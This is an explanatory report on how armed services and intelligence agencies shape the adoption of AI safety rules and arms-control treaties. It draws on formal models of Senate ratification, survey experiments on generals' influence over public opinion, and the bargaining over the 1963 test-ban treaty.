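# How defence and intelligence agency positions affect the adoption of AI safety rules and agreements

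## The agencies, their positions and the stages of a rule or treaty

Governments seldom limit a technology that their armed forces want without first consulting them. Soldiers, defence officials and intelligence officers advise on the limit, help to write it, carry it out and report on whether other states obey it. Armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI). This report examines how far agreement or disagreement inside these institutions changes whether a state adopts and keeps AI safety rules and international agreements on AI. The question has mattered more in Washington since 4 October 2026, when President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force that coordinates federal AI policy, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

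### The actors and what each has at stake

The term "security agencies" covers the uniformed armed services, the civilian defence ministry and the intelligence services. The armed services would have to fight within any limits a rule or treaty set. The defence ministry sets policy, buys equipment and answers to the head of government. In the United States it is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American military leaders can also give their own views, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services and their chairman) advise the president and testify to Congress. Intelligence services track what rival states are building and tell their government how likely it is to catch a state that cheats.

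Weapons laboratories and retired officials fall outside the term but often join the argument. Laboratory scientists design the weapons, so they can speak with authority on what a country would lose under a ban and what instruments could detect. Retired generals, admirals and intelligence chiefs hold no office, so they can say in public what serving officers may say only in private. Private companies do much of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that state laboratories did on nuclear weapons, so much of the technical knowledge is outside government.

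These actors want different things because they do different jobs. A service that relies on a weapon for its main mission loses more from a ban than one that hardly uses it, which may even hope to receive the money freed by the ban. Secrecy also divides them. Inspectors who visit foreign sites produce information that intelligence analysts want, but reciprocal visits expose a country's own sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, found throughout the field that more openness makes it easier to check compliance but puts state and commercial secrets at risk.

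Unlike laboratory directors or satellite analysts, commanders also have to worry that they can be prosecuted under the laws of war for unlawful attacks that they order, or that they know about and fail to stop. An officer may welcome or dislike a rule that keeps a person in control of a weapon, in either case because it makes clear who decided.

The American debate of 1961–63 over banning nuclear tests shows how closely agencies' views can follow their missions. There was no single national security view of the ban, as James Goodby, who worked on the negotiations as a young official, later described in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs and listened to its laboratories, had never liked a total ban, though its leaders generally accepted a partial one. The Central Intelligence Agency considered whether the United States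 could detect violations. It doubted that this was possible under a total ban but thought it feasible under a partial one. Robert McNamara, the civilian defence secretary, favoured a total ban because he expected it to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and believed that the United States was ahead.

### Positions, and what counts as agreement

An agency position is what a security agency officially says about a proposed limit. It can differ from the agency's private advice and from what the agency later does. For example, a government might propose that an officer must approve every strike an AI system recommends. If the defence minister tells parliament that the ministry supports the rule, that statement is the agency's position, whatever the minister's staff think of the rule.

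Consensus means that the agencies that matter for the decision publicly take the same side, for or against. For example, the ministry, the service chiefs and the head of intelligence might all testify in favour of the rule. Conditional consent is support in return for something else, such as money, programmes or exceptions. The air force chief might back the rule if missile defence is exempt and parliament pays for more operators. Division is open disagreement among agencies or services, between civilians and officers, or between serving and retired officials. For example, the army chief might speak for the rule and the navy chief against it.

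Outsiders often find it hard to tell consensus from conditional consent. Five agencies may publicly endorse a text after two of them have privately secured exceptions, so an observer who counts endorsements will overestimate how much the agencies have accepted.

### Three kinds of limit

Rules on military uses of AI bind the agencies themselves. An example would be a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The agencies have the most to lose from such rules and know the most about the subject, so their objections carry weight but are also self-interested.

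Safety rules on frontier AI developers bind companies. In the United States, these rules rest mostly on voluntary promises and existing law. Congress has passed no broad AI statute, although some states have legislated, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) describes a task force that works from current law. The main promise is an accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The task force met six of them on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, following the meeting, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. Security agencies are involved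 in such rules as customers who want the models and as holders of secret information about threats. The rules need not restrict the agencies' own activities.

International agreements can cover military uses of AI or safety rules for companies. They add the problem of verification, which means checking through inspections or intelligence collection whether the other parties comply. Past arms control is therefore most relevant to military rules and agreements between states. It is a weaker guide to safety rules for companies, because an agency can often support limits on companies while giving up little itself.

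### Where an agency can act

An agency can influence a text most easily while it is still in draft, because few people have seen it and changing a clause embarrasses nobody. Departments in Washington circulate drafts to one another for clearance, and a department that withholds its agreement can delay the text or force the dispute up to the president. It can also ask for a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law or treaty. Agencies bargain mostly over the parts that affect their own work. Goodby recalls that in the summer of 1962 the committee of senior officials that cleared the two draft test bans spent most of its time on the inspection procedures in the total ban, and passed the much simpler partial ban with little discussion.

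Once negotiation with other states begins, the agencies exert influence through the delegation's instructions, which they help to write. They also usually send officers and analysts to sit with the diplomats. Their technical advice can matter more at this stage than open opposition. If the intelligence services say they cannot detect a violation without inspectors on the ground, the delegation has to demand inspectors, and the other side may refuse. The head of government can still overrule any agency at this point, and does not have to do so in public.

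The argument over a treaty becomes public at the approval stage. Ratification is a state's formal acceptance of a signed treaty. In the United States, it requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. Service chiefs testify before the vote. Because a few undecided senators may determine the outcome, the chiefs can ask for concessions in return for their support.

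The agencies that argued about a limit often have to carry it out once it is adopted. The START treaties, which cut American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, relied on a Pentagon body, the On-Site Inspection Agency. According to Wasil and colleagues, it trained the American inspectors, organised their visits to Russian facilities and escorted the Russian inspectors around American ones; its successor, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, took over similar duties for the New START treaty of 2011. Implementing a rule on military AI would mean rewriting manuals, retraining operators and changing what the ministry buys, all of which a reluctant service can do slowly.

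Intelligence services supply much of the evidence on whether a country is complying with a treaty, and political leaders decide whether that evidence amounts to a violation and whether to say so. Under the first START treaty, a joint commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts handled disputes confidentially and by consensus. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, because it had refused to reschedule inspections and had failed to meet for a session of the treaty's commission. Both sides could see that conduct, but a government depends far more on its intelligence services when the suspected breach is hidden, as software inside a weapon would be.

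Withdrawal is the stage over which agencies have the least formal power. They can report violations, or argue that the country needs the weapon it gave up, but the political leadership decides. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Wasil and colleagues note that international inspectors kept confirming Iran's compliance for some time afterwards.

### Treaties, statutes, orders and unwritten understandings

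How much an agency can do at each stage depends on the legal form of the limit. The main forms in the United States compare as follows.

| Form | What adoption takes | Where agencies have leverage | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president's signature and two-thirds of the senators voting | Clearance of the draft, the delegation's instructions, testimony before the vote | Withdrawal; presidents have done this without a Senate vote |
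| Statute | A majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Testimony, and requests for exemptions while committees write the bill | Congress repeals or amends it |
| Executive order | The president's signature | Clearance of the draft and private advice | A later president revokes it |
| Unwritten understanding between leaders | The leaders' word | Little beforehand, a great deal in carrying it out | Either leader drops it |

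A president who expects trouble in the Senate might prefer the options in the lower rows of the table, but Congress restricted their use for arms limits in the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961). Section 33 bars any action that would oblige the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces or armaments, except by treaty or further legislation. The section is still in the federal code, and the legal database Counsel Stack records its amendments. A president can order the armed forces to follow a policy on AI weapons, which the next president can cancel, but needs the approval of Congress or the Senate to make a binding promise to another state to limit such weapons.

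The bottom row has a recent example. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more broadly of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

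This limit required no Senate vote and no testimony from generals. But because it has no text, the two militaries can decide what "involved" means. An officer who approves a list of two hundred targets drawn up by software is involved, in a sense. Of the forms an agreement can take, this one gives agencies the least say over adoption, but it may give them the most say over what the limit means in practice.

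### A counterweight inside government

Military advice is harder to challenge when nobody else in government has the knowledge to answer it. A foreign ministry can challenge it, because it deals with allies and rivals and sees an agreement's possible benefits as well as its military drawbacks, but it also has other priorities. Goodby writes that in early 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk was more interested in a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons than in a test ban, while other parts of his department were busy with a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force at sea.

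Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961, at President John F. Kennedy's request, to try to give arms control a dedicated voice in government. The agency was small, with a usual staff of 200 to 300 according to the reference entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*. Its strength was its access to senior officials. Congress made the director principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state, and authorised the president to set up a procedure for disputes with the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. This procedure allowed the director's recommendation on a major dispute to go to the president even when the larger departments disagreed. ACDA also hired its own scientists, which the State Department lacked, so it could argue with the laboratories about detection on roughly equal terms.

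Staff at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wrote the draft that became the basis of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground, and steered it through the other departments a year before the Soviet Union was ready to discuss it. Goodby thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would likely have been delayed until a second Kennedy term. He is judging an agency he once worked for, and his claim can't be tested. He also gives great weight to Kennedy's personal interest and to constant pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. And he calls one navy captain's work inside the Pentagon indispensable in winning over the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs, which suggests that an agency meant to counterbalance the defence establishment still needs allies inside it.

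ACDA took part in most of the later nuclear agreements, but it remained part of the executive branch and was, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) put it, "no freer than any other agency to go its own way". Goodby believes that opponents of its purpose captured it at times, and other departments set up arms control offices partly to compete with it. The agency closed on 1 April 1999 and the State Department absorbed its staff, although The U.S. Government Manual (1998) still listed its director as principal adviser to the president, the national security adviser and the secretary of state. The director's title had changed less since 1963 than the president's need for the advice. Trump's AI task force has no equivalent member so far. The four officials in his announcement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), come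 from national intelligence, the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

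## Why legislators and voters listen to generals

A senator deciding on an arms treaty needs to know whether the country would be safe with fewer weapons and whether the other side will keep its promises. Few senators can work this out for themselves, because the answers depend on how the weapons perform, what inspectors and satellites can detect and what the rival government intends, and much of the evidence is secret. The president has seen the evidence but also wants the treaty approved. Senators therefore look for someone who has also seen it and would not accept a dangerous deal. During the 1979 debate over SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that most senators had no time to become experts on everything, "so you look around for somebody you can trust".

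### A model of the treaty vote

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) turns this search for a trusted judge into a formal model with three American actors. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal legislator is the senator whose vote decides whether the treaty gets its two-thirds majority. The endorser is another legislator, a defence specialist who either backs the treaty before the vote or declines to. The rival country will either carry out its side of the treaty (the "good" state of the world) or keep its weapons (the "bad" state). The president and the endorser know which it will do, while the pivotal legislator can only estimate the odds.

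Each actor values an outcome by the same formula:

(1 − m) + g · m / (m + mF)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, and mF is the rival's share. The United States has 1 − m left for other purposes. The fraction m / (m + mF) is the American share of whatever the two states are competing for, such as influence over a region. The weight g measures how much a person cares about that prize compared with spending at home, so a hawk has a high g and a dove a low one.

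In an invented example, both states spend 0.25, and a treaty would cut this to 0.16 each. If the rival complies, the American share of the prize stays at 50 per cent and everyone gains the 0.09 saved, whatever their g. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 0.25, the United States still saves 0.09, but its share of the prize falls to 39 per cent (0.16 divided by 0.41), a loss that hawks mind much more than doves do.

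| Actor | Change if the rival complies | Change if the rival cheats | Chance of compliance needed to favour the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.5) | +0.09 | +0.035 | None |
| Moderate (g = 1) | +0.09 | −0.02 | 18% |
| Hawk (g = 2) | +0.09 | −0.13 | 59% |

The dove gains even when the rival cheats, because the dove already thought the country was spending too much on arms. With g at 0.5, the best level of American spending against a rival at 0.25 is only about 0.10. The hawk needs a 59 per cent chance of compliance because the hawk gains 0.09 if the rival complies and loses 0.13 if the rival cheats. If q is the probability that the rival complies, the hawk's expected gain is 0.09q − 0.13(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 0.59.

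Suppose the pivotal legislator is this hawk and puts the chance of compliance at 50 per cent. A dovish president would sign the treaty whether or not the rival meant to comply. Because the legislator knows this, the president's signature and assurances, even if truthful, leave the estimate at 50 per cent, and the legislator votes no. A president with g = 2 would sign only if the rival was going to comply, so the same legislator could take that president's signature as proof that the treaty was safe. This is the reasoning behind the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that an anti-communist president could make peace with a communist state without looking weak.

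Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can also win approval for a treaty, though less easily than a hawk. A dovish president needs an endorser who knows what the rival will do and who would refuse to back an unsafe treaty. If the legislator always approved treaties without such an endorsement, a dovish president would have an incentive to offer the same terms even when the treaty was unsafe. The legislator therefore has to reject unendorsed treaties some of the time, and as a result some safe ones fail and some unsafe ones pass.

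Endorsers can demand concessions in return for their support. In the example above, a hawkish endorser gains if the rival complies, so it would support the treaty without a concession. But suppose the rival will go down to 0.16 only if the United States goes down to 0.10. An endorser with g = 2 now loses about 0.08 if the rival complies and about 0.28 if it cheats, so it will endorse the treaty only in return for a concession worth at least that much to it. The dovish president gains about 0.09 from this treaty if the rival complies and 0.04 if it cheats. If the president loses as much from a concession as the endorser gains, the president will offer a large enough one only when the rival is going to comply. A moderate legislator, who would gain from the treaty if the rival complies and lose if it cheats, can therefore rely on an endorsement even after learning that the president made a concession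 to get it.

Kreps and colleagues call the extra cost to a dovish president the "ratification premium". They expect presidents to pay it mostly through military spending that the treaty does not limit, because a favour unrelated to defence would make the endorser's assurance that the treaty is safe hard to believe.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive but thin. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia after 1945. Republican presidents tended to sign more of them and to win bigger majorities, although ratification rates did not differ significantly between the parties. They compared four in detail: SALT I and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which Republicans signed, and SALT II and New START, which Democrats signed. Senators demanded much more from the Democrats. Four cases can't rule out other explanations, such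 as worsening relations with Moscow, and SALT II doesn't fit the model well. Sam Nunn, the senator whose endorsement mattered most for that treaty, had a voting record slightly to the left of the pivotal senator's. His colleagues trusted him because he knew military affairs and had a conservative reputation, which a score based on all his votes doesn't capture.

### Where the Joint Chiefs fit

The endorser in this model is a senator, not a general. Kreps and colleagues leave the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it and study the concessions presidents make beyond those already made to the chiefs. They call the chiefs' backing "necessary" for ratification but "not always sufficient". In practice, the chiefs' opinion often reaches the Senate through a senator. For example, General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the Moscow Treaty, and Senator John Warner of the Armed Services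 Committee cited the military chiefs in concluding that it was the right agreement.

The chiefs are useful endorsers in the model's terms because they see the secret evidence and have a reputation for caution about giving up weapons. But unlike senators, they owe their jobs to the president. Kreps and colleagues note that these appointments are political and that presidents can often choose people who share their views.

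The hawkish legislator in the earlier example puts the chance that a treaty is safe at 50 per cent and needs 59 per cent to support it. If a chief endorses every safe treaty and no unsafe one, an endorsement raises that estimate to 100 per cent. If loyalty to the president would lead the chief to endorse half of all unsafe treaties as well, an endorsement raises it only to 67 per cent, which is still enough. Once the chief would endorse more than about seven in ten unsafe treaties, an endorsement can no longer raise the estimate to 59 per cent. A president who replaces independent chiefs with loyal ones therefore gets endorsements more easily, but those endorsements persuade fewer senators.

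Senators may also be unable to see what the chiefs received for their endorsement. The model depends on other legislators observing the concession, because they judge the treaty partly by how large the concession was. Promises of money in a defence budget are visible, but a private exception may not be. A senator who can't see it can't tell whether the chiefs endorsed a safe treaty in return for a small concession or a bad treaty in return for a large one.

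This also means that a senator should learn more from a general's support for a limit than from a general's opposition. In the example with the deeper American cut, the hawk opposes the treaty whether or not the rival will cheat, unless someone pays, so a senator can learn nothing about the rival from that opposition. A legislator who reasoned this way would discount objections from a service that always objects.

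The agencies' information advantage on AI depends on what a rule limits. Intelligence services might know little about whether China was obeying a rule on military software, but they would still know more than almost any senator. They may have no such advantage in judging the safety of a company's newest model, so a general who endorsed a safety rule for companies would bring a reputation for caution but perhaps little private knowledge.

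Party conflict increases the concessions a president must make to win an endorsement. In the model, an opposition senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no such motive, so an observer can't easily tell the two apart. Kreps and colleagues conclude that polarisation makes Democratic presidents concede more for smaller arms cuts and gives them a reason to avoid ratification by using executive agreements.

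### What voters do with a general's opinion

Most voters follow treaties far less closely than senators do. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found that 52 per cent of Americans had heard a little about the treaty and 31 per cent had heard nothing at all. People who know little about a subject may rely on whoever they trust, and Americans trust the armed forces much more than politicians. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) reports that public confidence in the military exceeded average confidence in the presidency and Congress by 30 percentage points in 2000, 56 in 2014 and 45 in 2024.

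Researchers have tested directly whether military leaders' opinions change minds, since trust in an institution doesn't prove that they do. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran a series of survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They asked Americans about military interventions abroad and told some of them what senior military leaders thought. Learning that the leaders opposed an intervention made people more likely to oppose it. Learning that the leaders supported it raised support, but by less.

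An earlier survey by the same three researchers shows the sizes of these effects most clearly. For *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 5,500 Americans online between May and July 2012. Some respondents read that military leaders favoured the action in question, others read that the leaders opposed it, and the rest read nothing about military opinion. Military opposition lowered support for using force by 7 percentage points and military support raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from CNAS, the think tank that published the study. The effects were largest among Republicans.

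These experiments concern the use of force, and there are reasons to doubt that the numbers carry over to arms control or AI. One reason is that a general's opinion may have more effect when it surprises people. If people expect generals to favour military action, a general who opposes it tells them more than one who supports it. A general who supports a limit on weapons would also be surprising, so support for a treaty might move opinion more than opposition does. But people may simply react more strongly to warnings than to reassurances, whatever the subject. In that case, a general's objection to a treaty would have the larger effect. The experiments on intervention can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that opposition to military action has more effect than support.

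People may also listen to soldiers about war because soldiers do the fighting. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, a study of France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that support for an operation depended significantly on whether people believed soldiers favoured it. Respondents thought willing soldiers fought better, and they cared whether the people going into danger had agreed to go. Neither reason applies directly to a treaty or a safety test for an AI model, but they might apply to a ban on autonomous weapons if voters came to believe the ban would send soldiers to do dangerous work that machines could do.

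Golby and colleagues also found that military opinion worked mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed, which is odd if the public is deferring to expertise. Brookings' *Which Military Opinions To Listen To*, a commentary on the 2012 survey, argues that officers deserve special attention on a mission's cost, length and feasibility, but not on whether the goal justifies the cost. By that standard, officers are experts on how a limit on AI weapons would affect operations but have no special authority on whether an agreement with China is good policy, a distinction many voters probably don't make.

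For arms control itself, the closest experiment concerns the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons outright and that the US government opposes. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans to see whether official arguments could turn them against it. Three groups of respondents each read a different government argument against joining, a fourth received a cue about the views of a social group, and a control group received no message. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, later reran the analysis and reported these changes in support for joining:

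| Message against the treaty | Change in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Enforcement and verification are weak | −19.1 |
| The country needs its weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| A social group opposes the treaty | −10.4 |
| The treaty undermines the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. Daarstad and colleagues found no coding errors that undermined the result, and it held when they classified respondents' party loyalties differently. In the original study, Republicans responded most to the security argument and Democrats to the argument about weak enforcement. None of the messages had much effect on people's wider views of nuclear weapons.

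The experiment provides little evidence about generals in particular, because the arguments came from the US government and not from officers. Its two largest effects are more than twice the 7-point effect in the 2012 survey, but respondents here read reasons as well as a position, the treaty was probably unfamiliar to many of them, and nobody put the other side's case, as supporters would in a real debate. The interviews also date from August 2019. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a reply to the replication, Herzog and colleagues themselves wondered whether the results would look the same after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Still, the claim that nobody can check compliance, a question on which intelligence services advise, reduced support for the treaty at least as much as a direct appeal to national security.

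Experts have less influence on public opinion once the parties have divided over an issue. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine survey experiments on subjects including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. On some issues, any message could shift opinion, even one from an unnamed expert or an expert on the other side. On the most polarised issues, only messages with a party label made a difference. Generals would therefore have the most influence on public opinion about AI rules before the parties divide over them.

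Much of the public takes retired officers to speak for the serving forces. Researchers reported on the political science site Good Authority that roughly 60 per cent of the public said retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely reflect those of people on active duty, as did almost 80 per cent of civilians who said they follow military news closely. The researchers also found that partisan statements by retired generals shift few political attitudes. A retired general who defends or attacks an AI agreement may therefore lead voters to think the armed forces agree, but may not change many votes.

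### Why the visible record misleads

The match between the chiefs' testimony and Senate votes is an unreliable measure of the chiefs' influence, because presidents affect the testimony before anyone gives it. Presidents appoint the chiefs, and a president who picks sympathetic ones will get their support for treaties that might have passed without it. Counting the treaties that passed with military support therefore overstates the effect of that support. Presidents also drop or rewrite proposals before a vote if the chiefs would fight them, so a count of open conflicts misses much of the chiefs' power.

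In a hypothetical case, a government considers ten limits and the chiefs dislike six. The president abandons four of these and rewrites the other two until the chiefs accept them. The Senate then receives six proposals, all with military support, and approves five. The chiefs have stopped four limits and changed two before any vote, but an outsider sees only chiefs who never oppose a proposal and a Senate that usually agrees with them.

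The real record has gaps of this kind. Kreps and colleagues report that the Nixon administration did not seek a ban on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads when it negotiated SALT I, partly because the chiefs would not have supported one. That decision does not appear in any roll call. The Senate rejected only one of the 15 treaties on their list, the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it voted down in 1999. This is weak evidence that approval is easy, because the list leaves out treaties that presidents never signed.

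The objection is sound, but parts of it can be checked. If presidents could always appoint compliant chiefs, they would not have to bargain with them. Yet Nixon made concessions to the chiefs over SALT I, and Carter did over SALT II, which suggests that the chiefs had some independent power. Nixon's concessions are weaker evidence because his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said that the administration had intended to take those steps anyway. Carter's experience also suggests that the chiefs' support is not decisive, since he had it and still had to find a senator to vouch for the treaty.

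Survey experiments avoid the problem of appointments because researchers, rather than the president, decide who hears a general's opinion. They show that the opinion itself can change minds. But they measure only the last stage of the process, the effect on voters, so they can't detect earlier influence, such as officials removing a clause from a draft. They also ensure that every respondent hears the message, while voters in real politics may not.

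Presidents also choose when the public hears from the military. Maxey describes research with Michael Kenwick on presidential speeches about intervention during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Presidents were more likely to mention military advisers in speeches with a negative tone, such as those that prepared the public for casualties. If they do the same with treaties, they will advertise military support most when a treaty is already in trouble. Comparing treaties with and without advertised support could then make the support look useless, or even harmful, when it had prevented a worse result.

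A better test of the chiefs' influence on treaties would look at cases in which a president had to rely on chiefs a predecessor had chosen. Testing their influence on drafts requires the drafts themselves, each agency's objections, and the changes that followed. Historians can sometimes assemble these records for a nuclear treaty decades later. For recent AI rules, they mostly have only the finished text, and an agency that won its exception during drafting has no reason to complain in public.

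## What militaries ask in return for their consent

Armed forces often support a limit only if they get something in return, and they usually bargain for it in private. The bargaining over the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is easier to trace than most because many of the American papers on it are now public. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In mid-July 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that such a ban would put the United States at a military disadvantage, but four weeks later they supported it on certain conditions.

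### From objection to consent in four weeks

Years of talks on a complete nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections, which Moscow regarded as a cover for spying. On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. President Kennedy sent a senior diplomat, Averell Harriman, to Moscow, and the negotiators finished in ten days, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

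Kennedy was worried about the chiefs before Harriman left. On 9 July their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told him that several of them disliked the idea of a ban and might say so to Congress. Kennedy accepted that they should testify freely once he had presented his own case (tape released by the John F. Kennedy Library, 2007). But he feared that a formal judgement against the ban would leak while Harriman was negotiating, in which case "we would be in a terrible shape".

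The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), which stayed secret, called a limited test ban "militarily disadvantageous", though less risky than a complete one. The chiefs wrote that the United States could not test very large bombs or missile defence designs, or learn how nuclear explosions affect protected missile sites, and that Soviet scientists probably already knew more about several of these subjects. They also thought the Soviet Union could hide some tests, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere. Even good evidence of cheating might be of little use, because American experts would have to agree on it, world opinion would have to accept it, and friendly governments might press Washington to overlook it. The chiefs concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify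 the treaty.

On 21 July 1963, with the Moscow talks on a nuclear test ban nearly over, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a new paper on whether the ban was in the American interest. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, objected. According to his own note of the meeting, published as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), he argued that the government had already decided and that the paper would leak, making it look as if officials were questioning the ban long after endorsing it. McCone expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff to protest but doubted that the public or Congress would be very receptive to their objections. McNamara withdrew the proposal.

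The chiefs could no longer change the treaty's text, but they had not yet told the Senate what they thought of it. On 27 July, General Taylor sent the secretary of state seven political questions and wrote that the answers would have "an important bearing" on the chiefs' position (Taylor 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*). The questions included why Moscow now wanted the treaty, whether it would widen the split between the Soviet Union and China, and what would follow if the United States rejected it.

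The three governments signed on 5 August. A week later the chiefs set out their position in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They had changed their conditions since July:

| Subject | 16 July | 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet technical lead | The Soviet Union must have no lead of military importance at ratification | It must have no important lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty |
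| Secret Soviet tests | They must have no significant effect on relative strength | They must have no seriously adverse effect on the military balance |
| Withdrawal | It must be simple, and the United States must be willing to leave on reasonable evidence of cheating | It must be simple and possible without undue delay |
| American underground tests | A condition for accepting the treaty | A programme to accompany the treaty |
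| Readiness to test in the atmosphere | A condition for accepting the treaty | A programme to accompany the treaty |
| Political benefits | They must be "overriding" | They can compensate for a shortfall on Soviet leads or secret tests |

The chiefs asked for four programmes, which became known as safeguards. They wanted "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, and modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists. They also wanted the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or American security required it, and better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. None of this required changing the treaty. The chiefs wrote that their most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" might make Americans and their allies less willing to spend on defence.

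Their conclusion had changed more than their view of the weapons balance. In both papers they said the Soviet Union led in very large bombs. In July they thought secret tests might bring Soviet progress that the United States could not match, but in August they called the likely gain "a relatively minor factor", provided the safeguards were adequate. In August they also gave weight to political benefits, especially a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing, and judged that these offset the technical losses.

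### The hearings and the vote

Senators asked each chief whether he would have favoured the test-ban treaty if the negotiators had not already initialled it. The heads of the army, navy and Marine Corps indicated that they probably would have. General Curtis LeMay of the air force answered, "I would think that I would have been against it", according to Time's *Defense*, a report from August 1963. He wanted a bomb of more than 50 megatons and said the air force had asked for one as early as 1954. The chiefs' joint statement said they had not previously regarded the very large weapons ruled out by the treaty as important, so the services disagreed on this point despite the agreed text. Still, LeMay recommended ratification. All the chiefs stressed that their support depended on continued underground testing, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*.

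General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, opposed the treaty outright. Without warning McNamara, he told a Senate subcommittee in a closed hearing that it was "not in the best interests" of the United States. Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, also opposed it, mainly because he believed it would stop the country from perfecting a missile defence. The Pentagon's research chief, Harold Brown, disagreed with Teller. Senator Thomas Kuchel of California asked Willard Libby, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, how a senator should decide when the chiefs approved and other famous commanders did not, and Libby told him he would have to make up his own mind.

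McCone testified for the treaty, as Time also reported. In *Director's Testimony on the Test Ban Treaty*, a memo to McCone, the CIA's legislative counsel John Warner (1963; not the later senator) wrote that thirteen senators had mentioned McCone in the debate, and that most of them had urged their colleagues to read his testimony before voting. McCone was persuasive partly because he was, in the words of a CIA history posted on The Black Vault, "a conservative Republican in a liberal Democratic administration". He had also raised doubts himself, warning on 2 July in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* (McCone, 1963) that a test ban would preserve the Soviet lead in the heaviest weapons. But he seems to have received nothing in return for his support. He told a friend that he could not oppose an atmospheric ban because he had favoured one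 since 1959.

Senate leaders of both parties wanted the safeguards in writing. Kennedy gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of 10 September, which the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, read to the Senate the next day. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told senators that the letter confirmed what officials had promised in the hearings, according to the Congressional Record extract in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), a report for Congress, Medalia credits the assurances with winning Dirksen's support and, with it, the Senate's.

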